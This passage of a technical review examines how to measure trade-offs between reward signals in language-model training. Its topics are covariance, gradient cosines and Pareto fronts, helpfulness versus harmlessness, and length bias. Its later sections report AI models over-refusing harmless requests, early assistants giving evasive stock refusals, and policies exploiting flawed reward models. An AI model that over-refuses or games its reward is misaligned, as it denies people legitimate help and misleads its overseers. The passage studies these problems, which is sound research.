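The developer can correct the exaggeration by choosing the policies on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another. Rame and colleagues do this for a single user's preferences. They choose the proportions of the average on validation examples, then use the model on test examples. New prompts don't remove luck in training. A policy from a lucky run may really be better, but the same method may not produce another like it. Only repeated training with new random seeds can show whether the method is better.

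All of these fronts also use scores from reward models, which may not track human judgement. A policy that exploits a flaw in one reward model can appear to push the front outwards while its answers get worse. Takakura and colleagues trained with reward models of 4 billion parameters and evaluated with models of 32 billion instead of human raters, because human ratings can be expensive. The larger models should catch some flaws specific to the smaller ones, but both come from the Qwen family, so they may share others, such as a preference for long answers. A developer can check for shared flaws by having people compare answers from a few policies along the front, separately on each dimension.

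## Why can the measures give different verdicts on the same rewards?

For the same policy and the same two rewards, a developer can find a negative covariance, a positive gradient cosine and no trade-off on the Pareto front, even if all three are calculated exactly. The results differ because the measures correspond to different changes to the policy.

| Response | Probability | Accuracy | Politeness |
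|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but rude | 0.2 | 1 | −4 |
| Polite but wrong | 0.2 | −4 | 1 |

Both rewards average zero. For accuracy, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8. Their covariance is therefore the average of their product:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1.

Each reward has a variance of 4, so the correlation is −1/4 = −0.25, which looks like a mild conflict.

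We need parameters to calculate gradients, so suppose the policy has one for each response, called a *logit*. The softmax formula, πᵢ = e^θᵢ / (sum of all e^θ), turns the logits θ into probabilities π. The gradient is then (0.6, 0.2, −0.8) for accuracy and (0.6, −0.8, 0.2) for politeness. Their dot product is 0.36 − 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.04 and each gradient has a squared length of 1.04, so the cosine is about +0.04. This looks like independence, or very slight harmony.

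Finally, a policy that always gives the correct and polite response scores (1, 1), the maximum on both rewards. Without a KL cap, the front is therefore a single point and there is no trade-off.

### What training does to the two scores

Suppose the developer trains for accuracy alone, using the exponential reweighting that is optimal under a KL limit. The wrong response dies out. The other two are equally accurate, so they keep their ratio of 3 to 1 and end up with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Accuracy reaches 1, but politeness falls from 0 towards 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25. (That this equals the correlation is a coincidence. Doubling the scores would double the endpoint but not the correlation.)

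If the developer instead trains the model on the sum of the two rewards, the responses score 2, −3 and −3. The model learns to give the first response, and both rewards rise to 1.

The covariance is negative because the policy makes two mistakes that never occur in the same response. When training removes wrong answers, their probability goes to the other answers, including the rude ones. The covariance here equals −25 times the probability of a rude answer times the probability of a wrong one, so it stays negative as long as the policy makes both mistakes, however rarely. Measuring it again later in training would not correct the impression of conflict.

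Lu and Jiang prove the general rule. If one small step of size η reweights responses in favour of a score s, then the average of any reward r changes by approximately

η × Cov(r, s),

averaged over prompts. With accuracy as s, politeness changes by −η. With the sum as s, each reward changes by η times its own variance plus the covariance, or 4 − 1 = +3. So the covariance between two rewards predicts what happens to one when training favours the other. For joint training, the developer needs each reward's covariance with the combined score.

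The weights can also change the verdict. With a weight of 0.95 on accuracy and 0.05 on politeness, the covariance of politeness with the weighted sum is 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 = −0.75. Politeness therefore falls at first, to about −0.12, and then rises to 1. A developer who stopped at the low point would have seen interference, even though the two rewards do not trade off.

The outcome is different if the developer trains for accuracy by moving the three logits in small steps along the ordinary gradient. This training favours the correct and polite response over the correct but rude one, because the polite one is already more common. By the time the probability of the wrong response has fallen to 1%, politeness has risen to about 0.57, and it keeps rising towards 1. The slightly positive cosine therefore had the right sign for this kind of training, and the negative covariance for the other kind.

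The front depends on the KL budget but not on the route that training takes. Moving all the probability to the best response requires a KL divergence of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Under a cap of 0.223, the policy can reach (1, −0.25) or about (0.75, 0.75), but not (1, 1), so the two rewards trade off.

### Where the difference in sign comes from

For a softmax with one logit per response, the ordinary gradient of a reward has the entries

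πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives this formula, in which a response's probability multiplies its advantage. When we take the dot product of two such gradients, each response's probability appears twice:

g₁ · g₂ = Σ πᵢ² × (r₁ᵢ − r̄₁) × (r₂ᵢ − r̄₂).

The covariance has the same form, but with πᵢ in place of πᵢ². In the example, the best response has three times the weight of either mistake in the covariance and nine times the weight in the gradient product, and this difference is enough to change the sign. If all responses were equally likely, the signs would always agree, and the cosine would equal the correlation.

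This makes the cosine depend on details that have nothing to do with the rewards. Suppose the policy words its correct and polite answer in three ways, each with probability 0.2. Its accuracy, its politeness and the covariance are unchanged, but the cosine is now −0.25. Or suppose the developer keeps the original three responses and stores twice the first logit as the parameter. The policy gives the same answers with the same probabilities, so the covariance is again unchanged, but the cosine becomes −0.30.

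The standard account of this problem is by Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. The ordinary gradient is the steepest way up only if we measure the size of an update by the usual straight-line distance between parameters, which he calls an ad hoc choice. He replaces it with the *Fisher metric*, which measures how much an update changes the probabilities of responses. It gives the same distance however the parameters are defined, and for small updates its square is about twice the KL divergence. The steepest direction under this metric is the *natural gradient*. To obtain it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix,

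F = average of (∇ log π)(∇ log π)ᵀ.

For the three-response policy, F has the effect of multiplying each entry of a list by that response's probability, provided the list averages zero. Its inverse undoes this, so the natural gradient is simply the list of advantages, rᵢ − r̄. (F has no strict inverse here, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, but this doesn't affect the result.) Taking the dot product of one reward's ordinary gradient with the other's natural gradient then gives

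Σ πᵢ × (r₁ᵢ − r̄₁) × (r₂ᵢ − r̄₂) = Cov(r₁, r₂).

So the covariance is also an inner product of the two gradients, but under a different metric. Dividing it by the gradients' lengths under that metric gives the correlation, −0.25. A natural-gradient step also adds a multiple of each response's advantage to its logit, which is the same exponential reweighting as before.

How much the choice of metric matters in practice depends on how uneven the probabilities are. One of Kakade's experiments, on a problem with two states, is an extreme case, though it concerns rarely visited states instead of rare responses. Ordinary gradient ascent weighted its updates for each state by how often the policy visited it, so it made little progress on the rarer one. Natural gradient ascent reached the best policy about ten million times sooner.

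### What does not carry over to large networks

The gradient product equals the covariance when the model has a separate logit for every possible response. A language model has far more possible responses than parameters, so it can't raise or lower each response's probability independently. Kakade shows that the natural gradient then fits the advantages by least squares, using a weighted sum of the derivatives of each response's log-probability. The natural-gradient product is therefore the covariance between the two *fitted* rewards, which may have a different sign from the covariance between the actual rewards.

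Suppose the three-response policy has only one parameter. Raising it makes the correct and polite response more likely, and the other two always stay equally likely. The covariance of the rewards is still −1, but it reflects a trade-off that this policy cannot make. The natural-gradient product is now +1.5, and any parameter change that improves accuracy also improves politeness.

The exact natural gradient is also impractical to compute for large models. The Fisher matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters (Abrahamsen, 2025, *ISOPO*), so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. PPO and GRPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, only approximate a natural-gradient step, by taking several ordinary steps while discouraging large changes in probability. *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026) describes the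 central computational challenge of natural-gradient methods as applying the inverse Fisher matrix despite sampling noise and function approximation. Sampling noise is a problem even in the simple softmax case. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sampled natural gradient divides each reward by the response's probability, so a single rare response with a positive reward can add a large error.

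Real training therefore falls somewhere between the two rulers, and the optimizer changes the update further. In *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026), the updates for smaller files and for more faithful images opposed each other under Adam but aligned under SOAP, an optimizer that takes more account of curvature. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, trained with a method that removes all conflict from the gradients. After the optimizer processed the result, up to 86.3% of the proposed updates again conflicted with at least one of the gradients. Neither experiment used language models, but Adam and its variants are also standard for training them.

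Lu and Jiang's experiments on language models show how far the local measures can be trusted. In one case where the covariance matched the outcome, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with "helpfulness" scored by length, up to 150 words. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts, and it was the only reward with room to improve that didn't, ending 0.04 below its starting value. Conciseness also fell, but it had started at its maximum. On grade-school mathematics, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising quickly and 0.009 after it levelled off, as the rule predicts.

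But neither measure detected a large decline in accuracy on harder mathematics problems, from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance, and the gradient cosines were mostly zero or positive. Lu and Jiang explain the mismatch by noting that the covariance rule covers only one step at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the rule held at every step and almost never predicted a fall, there should not have been a long decline. Other possible causes are the shared parameters, the size of the steps and differences between training and test prompts, but the experiment does not separate them.

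*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reported a similar result for the cosine outside language models. It counted the conflicting pairs of gradients in every pass through the training data, and their presence or absence did not correlate well with performance.

### The four measures compared

In the table, a false alarm is a sign of conflict where there is no genuine trade-off, and a miss is the reverse.

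| Measure | What is sampled | Local or global | Cost | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between scores | A fixed collection of responses | Neither; it describes the collection | Scoring only | Two mistakes that never occur together | Differences in overall quality hide the trade-off |
| Within-prompt covariance | Several responses per prompt from the current policy | Local: the next small reweighting of responses | Almost nothing extra during reinforcement learning | Two mistakes that never occur together | The policy can still improve on both rewards |
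| Gradient cosine | Responses from the current policy, with a gradient for each reward | Local: the next small change in parameters | One gradient calculation per reward | A negative value that still allows both rewards to rise | Noise pulls the value towards zero, or the rewards share a KL budget |
| Estimated front | Trained policies | Global, for one class of policies and one budget | Many training runs | Weak training or chance differences between runs | Training stops while both scores are still rising, or exploits a flawed reward model |

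The covariance and the correlation can both indicate a trade-off where none exists, because both depend on how the scores vary together. They can also both miss a real trade-off, as in the earlier example of quality and allocation.

### An order for testing a new pair of rewards

Cheap tests should come first, but cost is not the only consideration. Some results are much easier to interpret once others are known.

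1. *Look for responses that are best on both rewards.* Sample about eight responses to each prompt from the current policy and check how often one of them has the top score on both. This comes first because, without a KL cap, two rewards trade off only if some prompt has no such response. In the three-response example, eight samples include the correct and polite answer more than 99.9% of the time. In about a third of such samples, one of the two mistakes is missing and the measured covariance is exactly zero. A person should read some of the winning responses, because a faulty reward model would mislead every later test as well. If no response wins on both, a better one may still exist, and it is worth asking a person or a stronger model to write it.

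2. *Calculate each reward's covariance with the combined score.* The same samples will do, with the weights that the developer plans to use. This comes before training because it can reveal that a reward is likely to fall at the start, when changing the weights is still cheap. It needs repeating during training, since the policy's responses change.

3. *Train on each reward alone as well as on both.* A score can fall during joint training simply because reinforcement learning is unstable. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on accuracy alone, it lost 0.06 from its peak, compared with 0.14 when they added clarity and conciseness, so most of the loss came from the combination. The single-reward runs also show the direction of the effect. Training for accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, but training for clarity alone left accuracy at 0.13, far below the 0.54 that accuracy training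 reached.

4. *If a score falls despite a positive covariance, compare its gradient with the update that the optimizer applied.* Unlike the covariance, this comparison takes the shared parameters and the optimizer into account. A negative dot product means that the update itself was harmful. If it is positive, the steps may be too large, or gains on the training prompts may not carry over to the test prompts. To compare two rewards' gradients with each other, the developer should use the same prompts for both. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found, with data on molecules, that gradients became steadily less informative as the overlap between the two samples shrank. Sampling separate responses to those shared prompts avoids the shared noise discussed earlier.

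5. *Estimate the front at two or more KL budgets.* This comes last because it needs the most training runs, and because the earlier tests help to choose the weights and catch faulty rewards before they spoil the whole set. It is still necessary, since no local measure can show what a very different policy would score. If a larger budget lets both scores rise to their best single-reward levels, the limit was the budget. If the loss remains at every budget, with well-tuned weights and repeated runs, a genuine trade-off for that class of policies becomes the most likely explanation.

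## Do helpfulness and harmlessness trade off?

Helpfulness and harmlessness do trade off on some requests, because the details that would help an honest user most would also help someone cause harm. But much of the trade-off that researchers have measured came from their data, rewards or training methods, and later work has removed a good part of it.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were among the first to measure the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected a separate dataset for each. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, workers deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour (*red-teaming*), such as helping to plan a bank robbery,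 and chose the more harmful reply. The reward model then learned to score the less harmful reply higher.

The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that does worse than chance on the other dataset must have learned something systematically wrong for that dataset. It probably learned to prefer whichever reply does more of what the user asked. That preference gets most ordinary comparisons right but most red-teaming comparisons wrong, because in red-teaming conversations the reply that holds back usually wins.

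These habits conflict, but a policy can avoid both and score well on both datasets by helping with ordinary requests and declining harmful ones. To reward such a policy, the reward model has to distinguish the two kinds of request, and Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models do this better. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Large reward models could also learn to judge summaries without becoming less accurate on helpfulness or harmlessness.

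### Why the early assistants became evasive

The tension appeared again when Bai and colleagues used these reward models to train policies. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good harmlessness score, and learning to give it is much easier than learning to be helpful.

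They attribute the evasiveness partly to having asked workers to pick the more harmful reply. They chose this design to explore the models' weaknesses, but each conversation then continued from the worse reply. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but not what an excellent response to a harmful request looks like. Such a response might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. The researchers reduced the evasiveness by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommend that others ask workers to choose the better reply.

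*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same company, adds that workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. It replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI judgements based on a short list of written principles, and kept the human labels for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the new assistants were less harmful than those trained entirely on human labels. However, the workers who compared the assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so part of the improvement may reflect a change in what counted as a good reply.

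### Reward models trained on both qualities

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used Anthropic's data to study what mixing the two goals does inside a reward model. They trained six small language models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, using three random seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models. They tested these reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks, in which a reward model has to score the best reply highest.

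XSTest, one source of these tasks, contains harmful prompts and harmless prompts with alarming words. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the right reply. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Prompts to refuse | Prompts to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

On both kinds of prompt, harmlessness specialists nearly always rate the refusal higher, and helpfulness specialists nearly always rate the answer higher. The mixed models do worse than each specialist on its best task, but they average 75% across both tasks, compared with about 52% and 51% for the specialists.

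Across all the tasks, mixing lowered harmlessness scores more than helpfulness scores. On average across the published figures, the mixed models scored 50% on helpfulness tasks, compared with 51% for the helpfulness specialists. On harmlessness tasks, they scored 61%, compared with 71% for the harmlessness specialists.

Tanwar and Atanasova also define *retention* as the share of test items that the mixed model gets right, among those that at least one specialist gets right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, and they conclude that joint training preserves only part of what the specialists learn. But if the mixed model's correct answers were independent of the specialists', retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy, which averaged 0.50 and 0.61 on the same tasks. The measured retention values are only slightly higher, so they add little to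 the accuracy figures.

Next, the researchers switched off the 10% of neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active on each kind of data. The harmlessness specialists lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks, and the helpfulness specialists lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks. Accuracy on the opposite kind of task often rose, by about 5 points on average for the helpfulness specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that these neurons promote one quality and suppress the other.

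The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the damage merely made the scores less decisive. The 12-point drop combines falls of 22 to 30 points on six tasks with rises of about 25 points on the two tasks where the model should prefer an answer. On XSTest, the harmlessness specialists went from 98.7% to 71.2% on prompts to refuse, and from 5.8% to 32.8% on prompts to answer. Both figures moved towards 50%, which fits this explanation, and the scores also bunched more closely around zero.

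About half of the neurons on either specialist's list were on both lists, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons on only one list lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if the activity from both specialists moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.04, compared with +0.09. The two goals thus seem to compete for the same neurons when the reward model scores harmlessness, but show little sign of competing when it scores helpfulness.

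Harmlessness training appears to help reward models on one test of instruction-following, but the result may not reflect better judgement. The test pairs a reply that follows the instruction with a more attractive reply that doesn't. The harmlessness specialists scored 74% on it, and the helpfulness specialists 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to deceive. But on one of the ordinary instruction-following tests, the harmlessness specialists scored only 16%, against 96% for the helpfulness specialists. A reward model that simply prefers the less obliging reply would produce both results.

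All of these models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the accuracy lost by mixing may shrink as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 6 points below the average of its two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. This trend fits Anthropic's earlier results. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, but its largest mixed model varied a lot between seeds.

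### Which requests force a choice?

Some requests have an answer that is best on both dimensions, and others do not. The table gives three invented requests.

| Request | Most helpful answer | Conflict with harmlessness? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen program? | Full instructions | No. The request only sounds dangerous. |
| How can I get into an account without the password? | Full instructions | Yes. An owner and a thief need the same steps. |
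| Help me break into my neighbour's wifi. | Depends on what "helpful" means | Yes, if it means doing what the user asks. Not necessarily, if it means serving the user's wider interests. |

The account request is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A better model can sometimes work out who is asking, but if the prompt contains no clue, no amount of training will make the full answer safe. For the wifi request, whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends on how the developer defines helpfulness.

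Average scores depend heavily on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose one prompt in a hundred forces a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising the harmlessness score on those prompts from 0 to 10 would raise the average over all prompts by only 0.1. The same policy could therefore show almost no trade-off on an ordinary mix of prompts and a severe one on a test made up of dangerous requests.

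*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. But the sample included only safety-related prompts, so it can't show how common each category is in ordinary use.

### Replacing refusals with partial help

The paper describes a change in how OpenAI trains its models. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

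The new method, *safe completion*, scores the answer by how helpful it is and how well it follows the safety policy. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 0 for a severe violation, 1 for full compliance with the policy and in between for a borderline answer. A response earns a higher helpfulness score h by doing what the user asked, or by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The table uses invented scores for a dual-use request to compare the formula with the weighted sum 0.7h + 0.3s.

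| Answer | h | s | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| General guidance without the dangerous details | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

With these weights, the sum rewards the full instructions most, but the product never does, because a safety score of zero makes the product zero however helpful the response is. The product also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal.

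To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion. On dual-use prompts, safe completion improved safety and slightly improved helpfulness. On malicious prompts, safety stayed about the same, while helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which they trained with safe completion. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

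The gain on malicious prompts may come from fuller refusals. A bare refusal scores 1 point, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or more by explaining its refusal, without giving users any more of what they asked for. The averages also leave out unsafe answers.

As a check that doesn't depend on this scale, human reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Forcing a choice between complying and refusing had therefore made the trade-off look worse than it was. Some conflict must remain on dual-use prompts, because general guidance leaves out details that an honest user may need.

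Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). Another approach is to put a limit on harm, much as MOPO sets minimums for its secondary dimensions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train a model this way, then test it on separate prompts and reject it unless they can be confident that its average harm score meets the limit. This method gives the developer more control over the result, but it doesn't remove a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a stricter limit can still make the model less helpful.

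### Refusing harmless requests

A model *over-refuses* when it turns down a harmless request. This makes it less helpful without preventing any harm. A model that can tell harmless requests from harmful ones can avoid this loss. If it can't tell them apart, refusing more of both may be the only way to make it safer.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 openly available models. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal.

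| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. But including models that do badly on both, like Airavata, can hide a trade-off, as in the earlier example of quality and allocation.

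Comparing individual models is more informative. Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both measures at a similar size, so a model does not need a high rate of over-refusal to be safe on this test. But these models are well behind current ones. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that the rate of unsafe answers depended considerably on which AI judge they used.

Safety training often increases over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models over-refuse noticeably after such training, and that its own method still causes some over-refusal. In *SAVeR²* (2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their own method rewards the model for reasoning explicitly about whether a request is harmful, and they tried it with and without harmless prompts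 that resemble harmful ones.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding the harmless prompts more than halved over-refusal and lowered safety by 3 points. The resulting model beat STAR-1 on both measures, so STAR-1's result was not on the Pareto front. But the resulting model still refused 22% of harmless requests, nearly five times as many as the starting model. Nobody has shown whether a better method could remove the remaining over-refusal in a model of this size.

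*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports a more favourable result for *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In its basic set-up, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks. When the researchers added an explicit safety check and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks. GPT-4o still completed 93% of the harmless tasks, and GPT-5 completed 99%.

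### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

Safety training can also lower a model's scores on mathematics, science and programming, even though correct answers in these subjects rarely conflict with harmlessness. Researchers call this loss the *safety tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as inevitable and cites an experiment in which better safety came with larger losses in general ability.

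*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe trade-off between safety and reasoning. The researchers trained s1.1-7B, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on about 1,000 examples of direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

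They suspected that the training examples were too unlike the model's own writing, so that learning them disturbed its usual reasoning. To test this, they had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training. Reasoning then fell only to 48.7%, while safety still reached 96.3%. They also tried training a small set of added parameters on the rewritten examples, instead of the whole network. This version scored 59.2% for reasoning and 98.7% for safety, both higher than the starting model's scores. On these tests, the original loss was therefore only an apparent trade-off.

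A model can keep its reasoning ability and still refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues also found that 10 safety examples could raise the average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the resulting models answered only 30% to 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 100% for the starting model. The models had often learned a stock refusal and repeated it whenever a prompt looked suspicious.

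Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, call the trade-off inherent, but they too attribute part of the loss to the training data. They think common methods teach models to associate memorised safety rules with refusal, so they let the model decide when to look the rules up instead. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, as Xie and colleagues do, and reports a good balance between safety and reasoning in the Qwen3 models.

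Sun and colleagues address the conflict during training by mixing safety prompts with reasoning problems and correcting the safety gradient as PCGrad would, while leaving the reasoning gradient unchanged. On the 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average ability barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. The gradient correction explains only a little of the preserved ability, because the model scored 93.1% on a mathematics test with it and 90.6% without it, and 33.7% on a programming test with it and 32.5% without it.

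The stable average also hides a loss in programming. The starting model scored 39.8% on that programming test, and every safety-trained version scored lower. But the 14-billion-parameter model trained by Sun and colleagues went from 50.0% to 51.2% on the same test, so safety training doesn't seem to necessarily lower programming scores.

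## Do concision and a warm tone cost accuracy or helpfulness?

Developers can often make a model's answers shorter, or moderately warmer, without a measurable loss of accuracy. Going further usually lowers accuracy or helpfulness, though better rewards or training data can reduce the loss.

Three claims about concision are easy to confuse, though each could be true without the others: raters and reward models score long answers higher, short answers contain less useful content, and models make more mistakes when they reason more briefly.

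### Why long answers score higher

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that reinforcement learning raised a model's reward largely by making its answers longer. Training models with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. They traced the bias toward length mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data. A helpfulness score with this bias will conflict with concision even when the shorter answer is just as useful.

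Rewarding length stops working if training continues. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter model one point for every 100 words and scored its answers with a separate, much larger reward model. The reward model's scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the answers kept getting longer. Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps, which may be why they saw no decline.

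Kim and Seo then looked for a simple reward that would keep the larger model's scores rising. Penalizing repetition made the eventual decline smaller. The best version also depended on the type of question. For open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, it rewarded long answers that stayed on topic and avoided repetition. For questions with a fixed answer, such as how many films a series has, it ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. With this reward, the scores rose throughout training on both datasets. Rewarding relevance alone did not work, so the larger model gave higher scores to longer answers on open-ended questions, as long as the extra text was relevant. But the larger model is also a reward model and may share the bias toward length.

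Some of the preference for length is probably justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) removes the effect of length from reward models but leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length. People often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and some users ask for detail. A reward model that ignores length completely could therefore undervalue useful content.

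To separate padding from content, a developer could write four versions of the wasp answer, with or without the allergy warning and with or without a sentence of filler. If the filler is as long as the warning, two of the versions have the same length but different content. Raters who prefer the padded versions have a length bias, while those who prefer the versions with the warning are responding to something useful. In the second case, cutting the warning to shorten the answer can make it less helpful. The published evidence supports both explanations but doesn't show how much of the preference for length comes from each.

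### Do brief answers contain more errors?

A model that has to be brief may have no room to correct a user's false assumption or mention an exception. The closest controlled evidence comes from a *Nature* study of tone, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). In one control experiment, GPT-4o rewrote chatbot replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the researchers trained three large models on the rewritten replies. The trained models' error rates on factual questions ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Training for concision therefore did little or no harm to accuracy, although the tone changed along with the length.

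In the same study, the error rate did fall slightly as answers got longer, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. At that rate, shortening an answer by 500 characters would add 1.6 points to the error rate. But this is only a correlation, and it could arise because models give shorter answers to questions they are less able to answer correctly.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared several *system prompts* (instructions a model receives before a conversation), including one for direct, concise and unemotional answers and one for a friendly tone with no mention of length. On three factual tests, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were 0.1 to 2.8 points less accurate with the concise prompt than with the friendly one. All six differences go in the same direction, but each score has a sampling error of about 2 points.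 Two of the tests are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about errors in longer explanations.

A more direct test would keep the tone fixed and ask the same questions under several word limits, including some questions that contain a false assumption. If tighter limits increase errors only on the questions with a false assumption, the likely cause is that the model has no room to correct it.

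### Shorter reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often try to shorten it to save time and compute. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers often lowers accuracy. The combined reward is

r = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong,

where γ is a small constant and length is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

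This reward can go wrong. Suppose the policy samples four solutions to a hard problem. Two are wrong, and the two correct ones are 2,000 and 9,000 tokens long. In the table, γ is 0.0001 and each advantage is the solution's reward minus the average reward of the four. The last two columns use a different penalty, which compares each correct solution only with the other correct ones.

| Solution | Reward, fixed penalty | Advantage | Reward, relative penalty | Advantage |
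|---|---|---|---|---|
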